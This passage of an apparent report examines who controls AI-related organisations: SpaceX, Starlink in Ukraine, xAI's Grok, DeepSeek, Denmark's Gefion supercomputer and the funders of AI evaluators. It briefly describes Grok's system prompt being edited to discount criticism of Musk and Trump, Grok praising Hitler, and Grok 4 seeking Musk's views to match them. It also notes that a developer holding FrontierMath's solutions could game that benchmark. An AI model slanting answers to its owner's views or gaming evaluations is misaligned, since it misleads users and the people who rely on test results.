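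Courts have so far upheld the 3% threshold. Southwest Airlines adopted the rule soon after a man with 100 shares objected to its decision to stop carrying bags for free. A federal court in Texas dismissed his suit in March 2026 (Jones Day, 2026), and the case has since gone to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas. Two business groups urged that court in September to uphold the dismissal (Curley, 2026, *Biz Groups Urge 5th Circ. To Back Texas Derivative-Suits Limit*). A reversal could weaken SpaceX's rule too.

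The 3% rule does not cover claims for a shareholder's own losses, such as a claim that SpaceX misled buyers of its stock. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX's Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications*, the shareholder must take such a claim to the Texas Business Court, or to private arbitration in Houston if that court finally decides that it lacks jurisdiction. In either place, the shareholder has no right to a jury and must bring the claim alone, without a class of other investors to share the cost.

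Someone who bought 100 shares at $200 in June and sold at August's low of about $105 lost $9,500, which would not cover much of a lawyer's time. SpaceX warned that the extra costs of these rules could exceed what a shareholder might recover. Courts may not uphold the ban on class actions, however. Federal law strongly protects such bans in arbitration agreements, but SpaceX's ban also covers cases in court.

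Shareholder proposals also face a 3% threshold. The sponsor must have held the shares for six months and must ask holders of at least 67% of the voting power for support. Since all shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18% of the voting power, the sponsor has to ask Musk.

Tesla's shareholders have more power over Musk. *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that committees of independent directors at both companies are studying a merger, and that the companies could agree on one by the end of 2026. Engadget's *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger* notes that Musk's vote would decide the matter at SpaceX, while at Tesla the holders of half of all shares, not just of those voted, must approve. Musk has about 20% of Tesla's votes. If those count and he votes in favour, he still needs three-eighths of the rest.

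The merger would reduce Musk's power at SpaceX but give him control of Tesla. In a scenario by Barclays analysts, he would own 37% of the combined company and have 56% of its votes, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Could Gain 56% Voting Control in $3.5T SpaceX-Tesla Merger*.

### Starlink coverage in Ukraine

SpaceX switched on Starlink, its satellite internet service, over Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022. The Ukrainian army came to rely on it for communications and guiding drones. Later that year Ukraine asked for coverage as far as Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, so that it could attack the Russian fleet there with sea drones, but Musk refused.

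Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) said Musk had ordered engineers to switch off Starlink coverage near Crimea. Isaacson corrected this after Musk replied that Starlink had never been active there. Musk said agreeing to a request to activate it there would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". He later said US sanctions prevented him from offering Starlink in Crimea without the government's permission.

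In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the order, that Musk had told a senior engineer in late September 2022 to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. According to the report, at least 100 terminals lost service, and a Ukrainian attempt to encircle Russian troops failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

The refusal over Crimea is easier to defend than the order Reuters described. A private company can reasonably decline to extend a civilian service for an attack, and the sanctions gave Musk a legal reason. Cutting off soldiers in the middle of an operation they had planned around the service is far more dangerous. In both cases the Ukrainian government could ask or protest but could not overrule Musk. The US Department of Defense gained some influence in 2023, when it began buying Starlink service for Ukraine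 under contract.

Musk's control has also worked in Ukraine's favour. In February 2026 SpaceX helped Ukraine block Starlink terminals that Russian forces were using without authorisation.

### Changes in Grok's answers in 2025

A developer can change a model's answers without retraining it by editing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user's question. In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and said the company had reversed the change.

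On 14 May Grok began answering questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk had promoted. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt early that morning, but did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, review changes before they took effect and monitor the answers around the clock.

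Publication did help outsiders, who could read in early July a new instruction that Grok should not avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction and apologised. It said that an update, live for 16 hours, had restored old instructions and made Grok imitate extremist posts by X users. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content that week, one of the few cases in which an outsider restricted the model.

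Musk's part is clearest in a less notorious change to Grok's answers. On 10 July a user complained about Grok's answer that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic" answer and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day Grok's answer was low birth rates, which Musk had long worried about. The *New York Times* later tested 41 political questions on Grok under successive versions of its prompt. By 11 July the answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions but to the left on about a third, so they did not simply shift towards Musk's opinions.

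Grok 4, released that week, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on contested subjects. xAI changed the prompt again, explaining that the model had looked for the company's or Musk's views so that its answers would match them.

None of this proves that Musk ordered the remarks about South Africa or Hitler. xAI's explanations may be accurate, but the company investigated itself, and the review it promised in May did not prevent the failure in July. No malfunction is needed to explain the change in the model's answer about birth rates, because Musk disliked the answer, announced that he would change it, and it changed within a day.

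### High-Flyer's money and Liang's control of DeepSeek

Liang made his fortune with High-Flyer, a hedge fund firm in Hangzhou that trades shares using computer models. The firm had assembled about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the US restricted their sale to China in 2022. Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, all of DeepSeek's money until 2026 came from High-Flyer's balance sheet, meaning the firm's own funds rather than its clients' investments. The Information attributes the money to Liang's personal wealth. The difference hardly matters for control, because High-Flyer was his firm.

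Liang increased his control of DeepSeek before admitting investors. In April 2026 he raised his direct stake from 1% to 34% by subscribing 5 million yuan (about $700,000) of new capital, according to Chinese registry filings cited in Digitimes' *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake*. He already controlled the partnership that held most of the other shares, but the direct stake alone lets him veto changes to the company's articles or capital, as well as a merger or dissolution, because Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes for these decisions.

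In June DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan, or $7.4 billion, in a structure meant to preserve the founder's control, according to Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026). Liang put in about 20 billion yuan himself, the internet company Tencent roughly 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. These investors hold their stakes through a partnership that Liang manages, have no votes and cannot sell for five years, The Decoder reported.

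The exception is China's state-backed National AI Industry Investment Fund. It bought its shares directly, can vote them and can sell them sooner than the other outside investors can, according to EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion*. The fund invested 1 billion yuan and owns roughly 0.3% of DeepSeek, based on Sacra's figure of about 351 billion yuan for the company's value after the round. All the outside investors together own about 8.5%, and Liang and the other earlier shareholders own the rest.

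Those figures may already be out of date. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek suspended a second funding round in July, days after remarks attributed to Liang about competition between the US and China went viral. The timing does not prove that the remarks were the reason. Sacra cites a Crunchbase report that DeepSeek then raised $15.9 billion in October at a valuation of $90 billion. If that is right, outsiders now own a larger part of the company, but their power depends on whether their shares carry votes.

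### What the Chinese state can require

The state fund's 0.3% stake is too small to decide a shareholder vote, though it may give the fund information that the public does not have. The Chinese government has much stronger legal powers over DeepSeek, which do not depend on owning shares.

China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The 2021 Data Security Law requires them to cooperate when police or state security bodies need data for an investigation or to protect national security. It also forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. DeepSeek stores its users' data in China, so the authorities could demand a foreign user's conversations, and the user would have little chance of learning about the demand or challenging it.

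China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services for the public there to uphold "core socialist values" and not to produce content that incites people to overthrow the political system. A service able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules do not apply to research that a developer has not offered to the public in China.

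Officials can also influence a company without a formal order. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and that technical problems with the chips delayed the model.

Liang had avoided investors because he feared they might interfere in DeepSeek's decisions, and he was especially wary of government-linked ones because of how their involvement would look, according to Tech.co's *DeepSeek Is Avoiding Investors, Fears Outside Influence*. Yet the only outside investor to receive voting rights in June was a state fund. The government can overrule Liang, which nobody inside DeepSeek can easily do, and its demands and his replies don't have to be made public.

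### What publishing the weights gives away

DeepSeek lets anyone download the weights of its main models. It released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 under a licence that lets people use, change and sell it. DeepSeek can't recall downloaded copies, raise their price or cut off someone who runs one. If the Chinese government ordered DeepSeek to close, R1 would keep working on other people's computers.

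Outsiders have also reversed one of DeepSeek's decisions. R1 avoided questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, or gave the official answers. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained a copy to answer them and published it as R1 1776. In July 2025 Grok's users had to wait for xAI to repair the model they were using. They could not retrain it themselves because xAI had not published its weights.

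Running a large model independently is expensive, however. R1 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, several times the memory of the most advanced chips of the time. A user has to buy or rent a server with many such chips, so many people use DeepSeek's own app or another company's service instead. Because the weights are public, several companies can offer the same model and these users don't have to depend on DeepSeek, but they still depend on whichever company runs it for them.

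As owner, Liang also controls every decision about the next model, including what data to train it on, what it should refuse to answer, when to release it and whether to publish its weights. People can build on the weights they already have, but a two-year-old copy is worth much less to someone whose competitors use the latest version, and few could pay to train a successor of the same quality. Liang has told investors that he plans to keep building open-source models, but they have no votes to hold him to it.

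Musk has given away less. xAI published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 and those of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when Grok 4 was already on sale. The Grok 2.5 licence forbids using the model to train other companies' models. An owner who publishes only superseded models helps researchers but keeps the models customers will pay for.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over that model only. People can keep the model they already have, but they gain no say over what the developer does next.

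### Commercial pressure and the power to overrule

People who favour a single funder argue that one person with enough money and conviction can ignore demands for quick profit. Liang told investors he put basic research and developing AGI ahead of short-term earnings. DeepSeek's early record supports him, since it gave away models it could have sold exclusively. Musk makes a similar case for his voting power at SpaceX. According to Barchart, he told *The Economist* in July 2026 that he needed to focus on projects that take five to ten years. SpaceX's shares fell the next month after the company announced higher spending on AI than investors expected and said heavy spending would continue.

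Both men still faced competition. The Information reported that Anthropic's Mythos model "spooked" DeepSeek and prompted it to raise money. Liang could refuse investors while High-Flyer could pay for a competitive model, but the cost of training rose until it no longer could. A single funder can run a laboratory without profit, or even without revenue and customers to please, but the laboratory still needs enough computing power to keep up with competitors if it wants to build the most capable models.

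Freedom from investors also removes people who might object for good reasons. No investor pressed Musk to change Grok's answer about Western civilisation, and none could have stopped him. Liang has used the same freedom to publish models that researchers around the world can study. Their choices differ because each depends on the owner's own judgment, and this structure offers no protection if that judgment fails or control passes to someone else.

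Outsiders could have a veto over a few decisions without stopping an owner from planning for the long term or resisting shareholders who want higher quarterly profits. Musk could keep his ten-year projects even if SpaceX needed an independent body's consent to cut off a service in a war zone, and Liang could keep his research programme even if someone outside DeepSeek had to approve the release of a dangerous model. Such a body would make some mistakes, and in China it would be hard to keep independent of the government.

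## Gefion: a national AI supercomputer paid for by a foundation

The directors who control Gefion, Denmark's first AI supercomputer, own none of it, unlike Elon Musk and Liang Wenfeng, who own much of what they control. Most of Gefion's operating company, the Danish Centre for AI Innovation (DCAI), belongs to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a commercial foundation that also controls the maker of the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy.

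Before Gefion, Denmark had no supercomputer built around graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models. The project's press release, quoted in PharmTech (2024), called access to computing power "a key roadblock" for Danish AI research. However, Danish researchers could already apply for time on LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland that Denmark had helped pay for.

### Who paid for Gefion and who owns it

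The Novo Nordisk Foundation committed about 600 million Danish kroner (€81 million) to the initial costs. Denmark's Export and Investment Fund (EIFO), a public company under the business ministry, paid 100 million kroner for a 15% stake. Computer Weekly's *Danish supercomputer to drive innovation* put the Foundation's net worth at almost €163 billion at the time, so its commitment was about 0.05% of its wealth. This valuation predates a steep fall in Novo Nordisk's share price.

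Gefion opened in October 2024 with 191 Nvidia servers, each with eight H100 GPUs, for a total of 1,528. It now has more than 1,540 GPUs, including some newer B300s, according to DCAI's *An AI supercomputer for Innovation at scale*. That is large for a Danish laboratory but small by international standards. IT-Online's *Europe deploys a record 35 new Nvidia AI supercomputers* (2026) lists IT4LIA with over 8,000 GPUs of a later generation, and the European Union wants to build four or five "gigafactories" with 100,000 GPUs each. Gefion can train a good weather model, but it can't match the clusters that train frontier models.

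In November 2026 the owners raised about 500 million kroner for expansion and admitted Netcompany, a Danish IT company that builds systems for governments:

| Owner | Stake in 2024 | Paid in November 2026 | Stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | 85% | About DKK 25 million | 52.6% |
| EIFO | 15% | DKK 150 million | 23.7% |
| Netcompany | None | DKK 325 million | 23.7% |

The price valued the existing shares at 875 million kroner, according to Netcompany (2026). EIFO ended with the same stake as Netcompany, worth about 325 million kroner. It had added 150 million, so its earlier stake must have been worth about 175 million, or 20% of the company. The Foundation's stake therefore fell from roughly 80% to 52.6% in a day.

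The Foundation still has a majority, but the deal left it without the two-thirds of votes that Danish company law normally requires to change a company's articles. It now needs the support of one of the other two owners, who can block a change together. Netcompany can also nominate one of DCAI's four directors. If EIFO has the same right, the Foundation chooses only half the board. The Foundation would lose its majority if DCAI sold another 72 million kroner of new shares to anyone else at the November price.

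### Who gets computing time

Anyone can rent Gefion. It runs on a commercial basis, with no application or approval process for research users, according to DCAI's *37 New Research Projects to Use Denmark's AI Supercomputer Gefion*. Customers pay for the GPUs they use. Before DCAI set its prices, it advised researchers to budget at market rates. The original owners agreed to reinvest all revenue in the project. Netcompany's announcement refers to a "commercially viable" platform but does not mention that agreement.

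The terms suit companies with a budget better than university departments without one. *Gefion HPC (Partner)*, a guide from the Danish AI research centre P1, warns academics that "Gefion is not free" and that they should expect to bring their own funding. P1 offers them a sandbox for small tests, but its users share 16 GPUs, about 1% of the machine, and each person can normally use at most four at once. For larger jobs, they need other funding, and P1 suggests a voucher from the Foundation.

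The Foundation offered 50 million kroner worth of these vouchers in spring 2025, to be used within six months. According to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Grants for access to the Gefion AI Supercomputer* (2025), an internal committee reviewed the applications and treated them as confidential. It chose 37 projects from six universities and four hospitals, in fields from vaccine development to ecology.

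The committee's influence depends on the price of a GPU-hour. At a hypothetical price of 20 kroner, 50 million kroner would buy 2.5 million GPU-hours. Gefion's 1,528 GPUs provide about 6.7 million when running day and night for six months, so the committee would have allocated more than a third of the machine's time. A scientist it turned down could still rent time on Gefion, but would need another funder.

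Other customers have closer ties to the owners. Novo Nordisk signed a multiyear agreement in June 2025 to use Gefion for drug discovery. Fierce Biotech's *'The opportunities are immense'* noted that the announcement did not specify whether the company would pay. The Foundation controls both parties to the agreement. Netcompany will contribute its own software for managing access and security on Gefion, so it has an interest in both DCAI's profits and the terms on which DCAI uses the software. There is no evidence that either company has received special treatment. But DCAI reports that Gefion is close to full, according to Mediafax's *Danemarca investește 67 de milioane de euro într-un supercomputer AI*, and giving one customer priority on a full machine delays others. DCAI could clarify whether its owners' companies receive special treatment by publishing its prices and the share of Gefion's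 time that those companies use.

How much this matters depends on how easily users could switch to another provider. A start-up with no sensitive data can rent similar chips from dozens of cloud companies. A hospital or defence agency that wants its data to stay in Denmark has far fewer options, so Gefion is currently a critical capability for such users. That may soon change, because the French company Scaleway said in October 2026 that it would open an Nvidia-powered site in Copenhagen.

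### What the Danish Business Authority can do

A founder creates a commercial foundation by irrevocably giving away money or a business. A charter sets out the foundation's purpose, and a board that must be independent of the founder manages its property. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's two main purposes under its charter are to provide a stable basis for the companies it controls and to support scientific, humanitarian and social causes. Controlling a business is therefore part of the Foundation's purpose, whereas US tax law generally limits how much of a company's voting stock a private foundation can hold.

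Under the Danish Act on Commercial Foundations, the Business Authority can demand information from a foundation's board and order an investigation. The board needs the Authority's approval to change the charter or to enter an extraordinary transaction that could put the foundation's purpose or survival at risk. If grants are out of proportion to the foundation's means, the Authority can order the board to increase or reduce them. Commercial foundations must also publish annual accounts, so anyone can see roughly what they own and give away.

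The Authority checks whether a board has obeyed the law and the charter, not whether it has chosen wisely. If the Foundation cancelled its vouchers and spent the money on malaria research instead, Danish computer scientists would be worse off, but the Authority would have no reason to object because both uses fit the charter. The Authority also does not decide who may use Gefion or at what price. It is not publicly known to have intervened over Gefion.

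Neither Denmark's parliament nor DCAI's customers can replace the Foundation's board if they dislike its priorities. The board chooses most of its own members, and employees of the companies the Foundation controls elect the others. The Authority can remove a director on narrow grounds, such as bankruptcy, a relevant criminal conviction or clear unfitness for the job, but not for making unpopular decisions.

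The public could also learn about DCAI through EIFO's stake in it. Denmark's national audit office, Rigsrevisionen, examines EIFO and has published a report on EIFO's management of green investments and loans, *Beretning om EIFOs administration af grønne investeringer og lån*. It could examine in the same way how EIFO manages the public money it has invested in DCAI. Journalists have less access to information, because Denmark's public records law covers a company only if public bodies own more than three-quarters of it.

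### How the Foundation replaced Novo Nordisk's board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation showed in 2025 that a foundation can exercise control actively, even without an owner who might lose patience. Through its holding company, it has about 28% of Novo Nordisk's capital and 77% of the votes. Its share of the votes is larger because it holds unlisted A shares, which carry ten times as many votes as the shares the public can buy. A shares make up roughly a quarter of the capital, and the Foundation's charter bars it from selling them.

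By October 2025 Novo Nordisk's share price had fallen by more than half in a year as the company lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in the market for weight-loss drugs. The board proposed adding a few new directors while keeping some continuity, but the Foundation wanted faster and more extensive change. On 21 October the company announced that seven of its eight shareholder-elected directors, including the chair, Helge Lund, would leave. Shareholders elected replacements on 14 November. The new chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, already chaired the Foundation and had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive until 2016.

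Other investors owned nearly three-quarters of the company and could not have stopped this. The Foundation's decision was also not reversed, unlike the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. The Foundation may have been right about the directors, since slow boards are a common complaint about companies in decline. But the episode shows that its votes are more than a formality, and it holds a majority at DCAI too.

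### What research finds about foundation-owned companies

Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, found that companies owned by foundations performed no worse than others on the Copenhagen Stock Exchange. Economists used to expect such companies to do badly because, without an owner who gains from higher profits, managers might grow lazy or expand the business for their own power and prestige.

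The evidence about time horizons is stronger. Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues (2018) found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* that Danish foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. A widely quoted estimate from this line of research is that about 60% of them last 40 years, compared with 10% of other companies. Foundation ownership probably doesn't explain all of that gap, because founders often hand over a business late in life, once it has proved it can survive, and few people set up a foundation to own a failing one.

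Hansmann and Thomsen (2021) avoided part of this problem in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* by comparing such companies with one another. They studied 113 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and measured "managerial distance", the degree to which a company's structure separates the foundation's board from the company's management. Companies with more distance performed better. Hansmann and Thomsen's explanation is that a distant board thinks like an owner and looks at results, while a board involved in management tends to defend its own decisions. The association could also exist because better-run groups choose to separate the two more. The finding still raises a concern about the Foundation, whose chair now also chairs its largest company.

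These studies cover businesses in competitive markets, where a brewery with an inattentive board loses customers. If DCAI neglected academic users while hospitals and drug companies kept the machine full, its accounts would still look excellent. The research therefore gives reason to expect DCAI to last and stay solvent, which is useful to a hospital planning ten years ahead, but it has little bearing on whether DCAI will share computing time fairly.

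### Biohub's cluster and Europe's public supercomputers

American philanthropists have funded a machine of similar size for a narrower purpose. In 2023 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic company of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, announced a cluster of more than 1,000 H100 chips for nonprofit research in the life sciences. The cluster serves Biohub, the couple's network of biology institutes, which said in 2025 that it would expand its computing to 10,000 GPUs by 2028. Biohub's scientists use the cluster to build models of cells and proteins. They have released several of these models, so outsiders with no time on the cluster can still benefit from the results.

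The funders of the Biohub cluster also set its direction, and a biologist who disagrees about what is worth modelling cannot appeal to anyone. That seems acceptable for a laboratory. Nobody has presented the cluster as national infrastructure, and the US government has not made its weather forecasts or hospitals depend on it. Gefion's owners make a larger claim. In doi.dk's *Companies and researchers now have access to Danish AI supercomputer* (2026), Ali Syed of DCAI compared it to basic infrastructure: "Nobody asks why we need a highway or a power plant." But people do ask who sets highway tolls, and in most countries a public body sets them.

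Europe's public supercomputers work on that principle. LUMI-AI, the successor to LUMI, will belong to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which the EU and participating states run together. The contract is worth €387.8 million, according to IT-Online's *AMD to power Europe's next-gen LUMI-AI supercomputer* (2026). EuroHPC will pay half, and a consortium of six countries, including Denmark, will pay the rest. EuroHPC's governing board, made up of the European Commission and the participating states, sets the rules for the EU's share of computing time, and the countries allocate their own. Scientists apply in open calls and normally pay nothing, and start-ups and small companies can also apply for free time. The European Court of Auditors checks EuroHPC's accounts, and the European Parliament votes each year on whether to approve how it spent its budget.

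EuroHPC is more accountable than DCAI on every test, but it is slower. LUMI-AI is due in the second half of 2027, three years after Gefion opened. By May 2026 the EU had twice postponed its formal call for gigafactory proposals, and critics doubted that anyone would use the gigafactories. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that nobody had been able to explain the business case to him, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026). A foundation can order chips without first convincing such critics, and if demand never comes, it loses its own money rather than the taxpayer's.

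### What Denmark gained and gave up

Computer Weekly reports that Gefion was completed only six months after the project was announced. The Danish Meteorological Institute, one of the first users, trained a weather model on it that runs in minutes rather than hours and approaches the accuracy of the institute's established model. The institute has since signed a multi-year agreement, described in DCAI's *DMI to use Gefion supercomputer in multi-year agreement*. Without the Foundation, the institute might have waited years for a comparable machine in Denmark, or rented one abroad.

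The state gave up the choice of what Gefion was for. DCAI gives special encouragement to life sciences, health care, the green transition and quantum computing. These are sensible subjects for Denmark, though two are close to Novo Nordisk's business. A ministry might have chosen the same list, but it would have had to defend it to parliament, and linguists or economists who felt neglected could have lobbied for a different one. Someone will have to make the choice again soon, because AI chips become outdated within a few years. EIFO expects Danish demand for AI computing to grow up to sixfold in five years, or about 43% a year, so whoever pays for the next machines will have more influence than Gefion's funders had.

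Ministers now describe Gefion as a national asset. In B.T.'s *Investering i supercomputer skal udbrede sikker AI* (2026), the business minister, Martin Lidegaard, called it an investment in Europe's "digital sovereignty". This is true in that a Danish company runs the machine on Danish soil under Danish law, but Nvidia supplies the chips and much of the software, and another American company, Digital Realty, owns the building. The state holds a minority stake in the project. It has used the same model again by investing, through EIFO, alongside the Foundation in QuNorth, a company that will buy a quantum computer.

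A government that lets a foundation invest first can still negotiate some of the terms. It could ask for a fixed portion of GPU-hours for public research, an allocation committee with members from outside the Foundation, published prices, and a right to buy the machine if the Foundation wants to withdraw. The best time to ask is when the operator needs money. In November 2026 the state put in about six times as much as the Foundation did, and the announcements of the deal mention none of these conditions.

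## Who pays the organisations that test AI models

A third-party evaluator is an organisation other than the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's safety claims. Such evaluators have more trouble finding someone to pay them than Gefion's operator does, because it can charge the people who use its machine. The public benefits from honest findings but doesn't buy them. Developers have plenty of money, but an evaluator that depends on them has a reason to go easy on their models. Evaluators have therefore turned to philanthropists, governments and investors, and several also take money from developers.

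### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024 the research nonprofit Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark, or fixed set of problems for comparing models. More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for it that nearly every model of the time could not solve. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

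OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for the FrontierMath benchmark, owned them and could see both the problems and the solutions, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it in public, and asked before the November launch but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work, yet many of them did not know. According to an online complaint, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, nobody had told them in December either, and most had believed only Epoch would run the test. Epoch then published the terms and admitted that it should have communicated more clearly.

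A developer that holds the solutions could train a model on them, and the score would then mostly reflect memorisation. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed not to do this, though only verbally. Even a developer that keeps such a promise can test each new version of its model on the problems and release whichever does best. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did either to get its score. But people had thought FrontierMath was an independent test, and OpenAI, the company with the most to gain from a high score, owned the questions.

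OpenAI's competitors were also at a disadvantage. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show anyone else the questions and answers. Google could find out how many problems its model had failed but could not study them, while OpenAI could examine each of its own model's mistakes.

Epoch's main remedy was a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model does much worse on these than on the rest, its developer may have used the other solutions. The comparison can reveal only a large advantage, because 50 problems is a small sample. A model able to solve a quarter of such problems could easily score from 13% to 37% on the 50 by chance. OpenAI would still see the questions, and could hire mathematicians to answer them. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry money before they took part,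 and to publish what access sponsors had to the data.

In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A correct solution counts as a failure if the answer key is wrong. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a FrontierMath data audit among its projects with OpenAI that year. One argument for letting a company see the answer key is that it has a strong incentive to look for errors that lower its models' scores, though it has less incentive to report errors that raise them.

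### How the main evaluators earn their money

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but says it has never accepted funding from an AI company. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), several foundations and Britain's AI Security Institute. METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote earlier in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it would accept them if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers.

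Developers let METR use their models extensively for free. This is an in-kind donation that a developer could withdraw.

Other evaluators charge developers on purpose. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges for consulting to avoid subsidising private companies, and it gives discounts to nonprofits and public bodies. Epoch tries to charge at least what an industry consultant would. They have a point, since a charity that tests a model for free saves money for a company that may be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But charging makes the developer a customer, which can choose a different evaluator.

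Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models deceive the people who run them, has become more commercial. It began with a grant recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* and became a public benefit corporation in January 2026. Apollo Research (2026) said it was setting up a separate team to build safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. Companies whose models Apollo assesses might therefore also be likely buyers of its software. Apollo promised in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) to help prevent a "race to the bottom" in the quality of evaluations, which would happen if evaluators competed to be the easiest to satisfy.

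| Evaluator | Legal form | Main known sources of money | Money from developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Foundations, individuals, a British government institute | Refuses it, but accepts free use of models |
| Epoch AI | Nonprofit | Coefficient Giving | Accepts paid projects and discloses the larger ones |
| FAR.AI | Nonprofit | Donations and consulting fees | Charges for its services |
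| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | A start-up grant, then commercial work | Sells evaluations and safety products |
| Irregular | Company | Venture capital and customers | Developers are its customers |
| Goodfire | Company | Investors, including Anthropic | Sells its technology to developers |

Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025, and in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI executive proposed buying it for more than $5 billion, four times its valuation that February. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* relays The Information's report of the talks. Goodfire's managers turned the offer down because they thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and had several developers as customers. They may well be right, but relying on those customers makes Goodfire's commercial future depend on the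 goodwill of the companies whose models it examines.

Indirect payments are harder to rule out. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that tests models for Anthropic, has received money from the OpenAI Foundation for its work on detecting new diseases. It keeps the two programmes apart, with different leaders and budgets. Still, staff who find a serious fault in an OpenAI model would know that their colleagues might lose a grant over a critical report.

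### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, supports much of this field. It gave Apollo its start-up grant and gave $36 million to Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack alongside METR. Coefficient's nine listed grants to Epoch since 2022 total $47.8 million, or about 96% of the donations for which Epoch publishes a figure. That percentage excludes small donations and Epoch's contract income. The largest grant, for $22.7 million, came in October 2026.

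METR's named supporters include pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy, which combine money from many donors. METR does not name Coefficient Giving as a supporter.

Coefficient's main backers are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Both were early investors in Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites Forbes' reports that the couple moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025, and that the shares made up at most 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, 0.8% would be worth $12 billion. Coefficient's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

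The writer Kevin Bass alleges that this money compromises METR's reviews of Anthropic. Protos reported the allegation without checking whether it was true. Moskovitz says the shares bring him no personal benefit, and Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says they did not go to Coefficient itself. Bass's argument depends on money passing through several organisations and then influencing METR's staff. Nobody has identified an assessment that METR softened for this reason.

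These replies do not settle the more general concern that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of AI companies. Stan (2026) argues this in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, and reports that Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. A damning report could in theory shrink the fortune that funds the next one, but the funder would still have plenty of money. If $12 billion of shares lost nine-tenths of their value, the remaining $1.2 billion could still pay for 33 grants the size of Redwood's.

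A more likely danger is that Coefficient changes its mind. If it decided to spend its money on malaria instead, Epoch would lose nearly all of its listed donations. Coefficient would be within its rights, and neither Epoch nor the public could appeal. Developers might then be the only funders able to replace the money quickly.

More money would not solve every problem these organisations face. METR announced $71 million of new commitments over six months in 2026, according to Protos. Yet Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers. The article also quotes METR's president, Chris Painter, as saying that METR was accountable to "the public and the public's well-being". His statement describes METR's purpose, but the public has no vote on who runs it.

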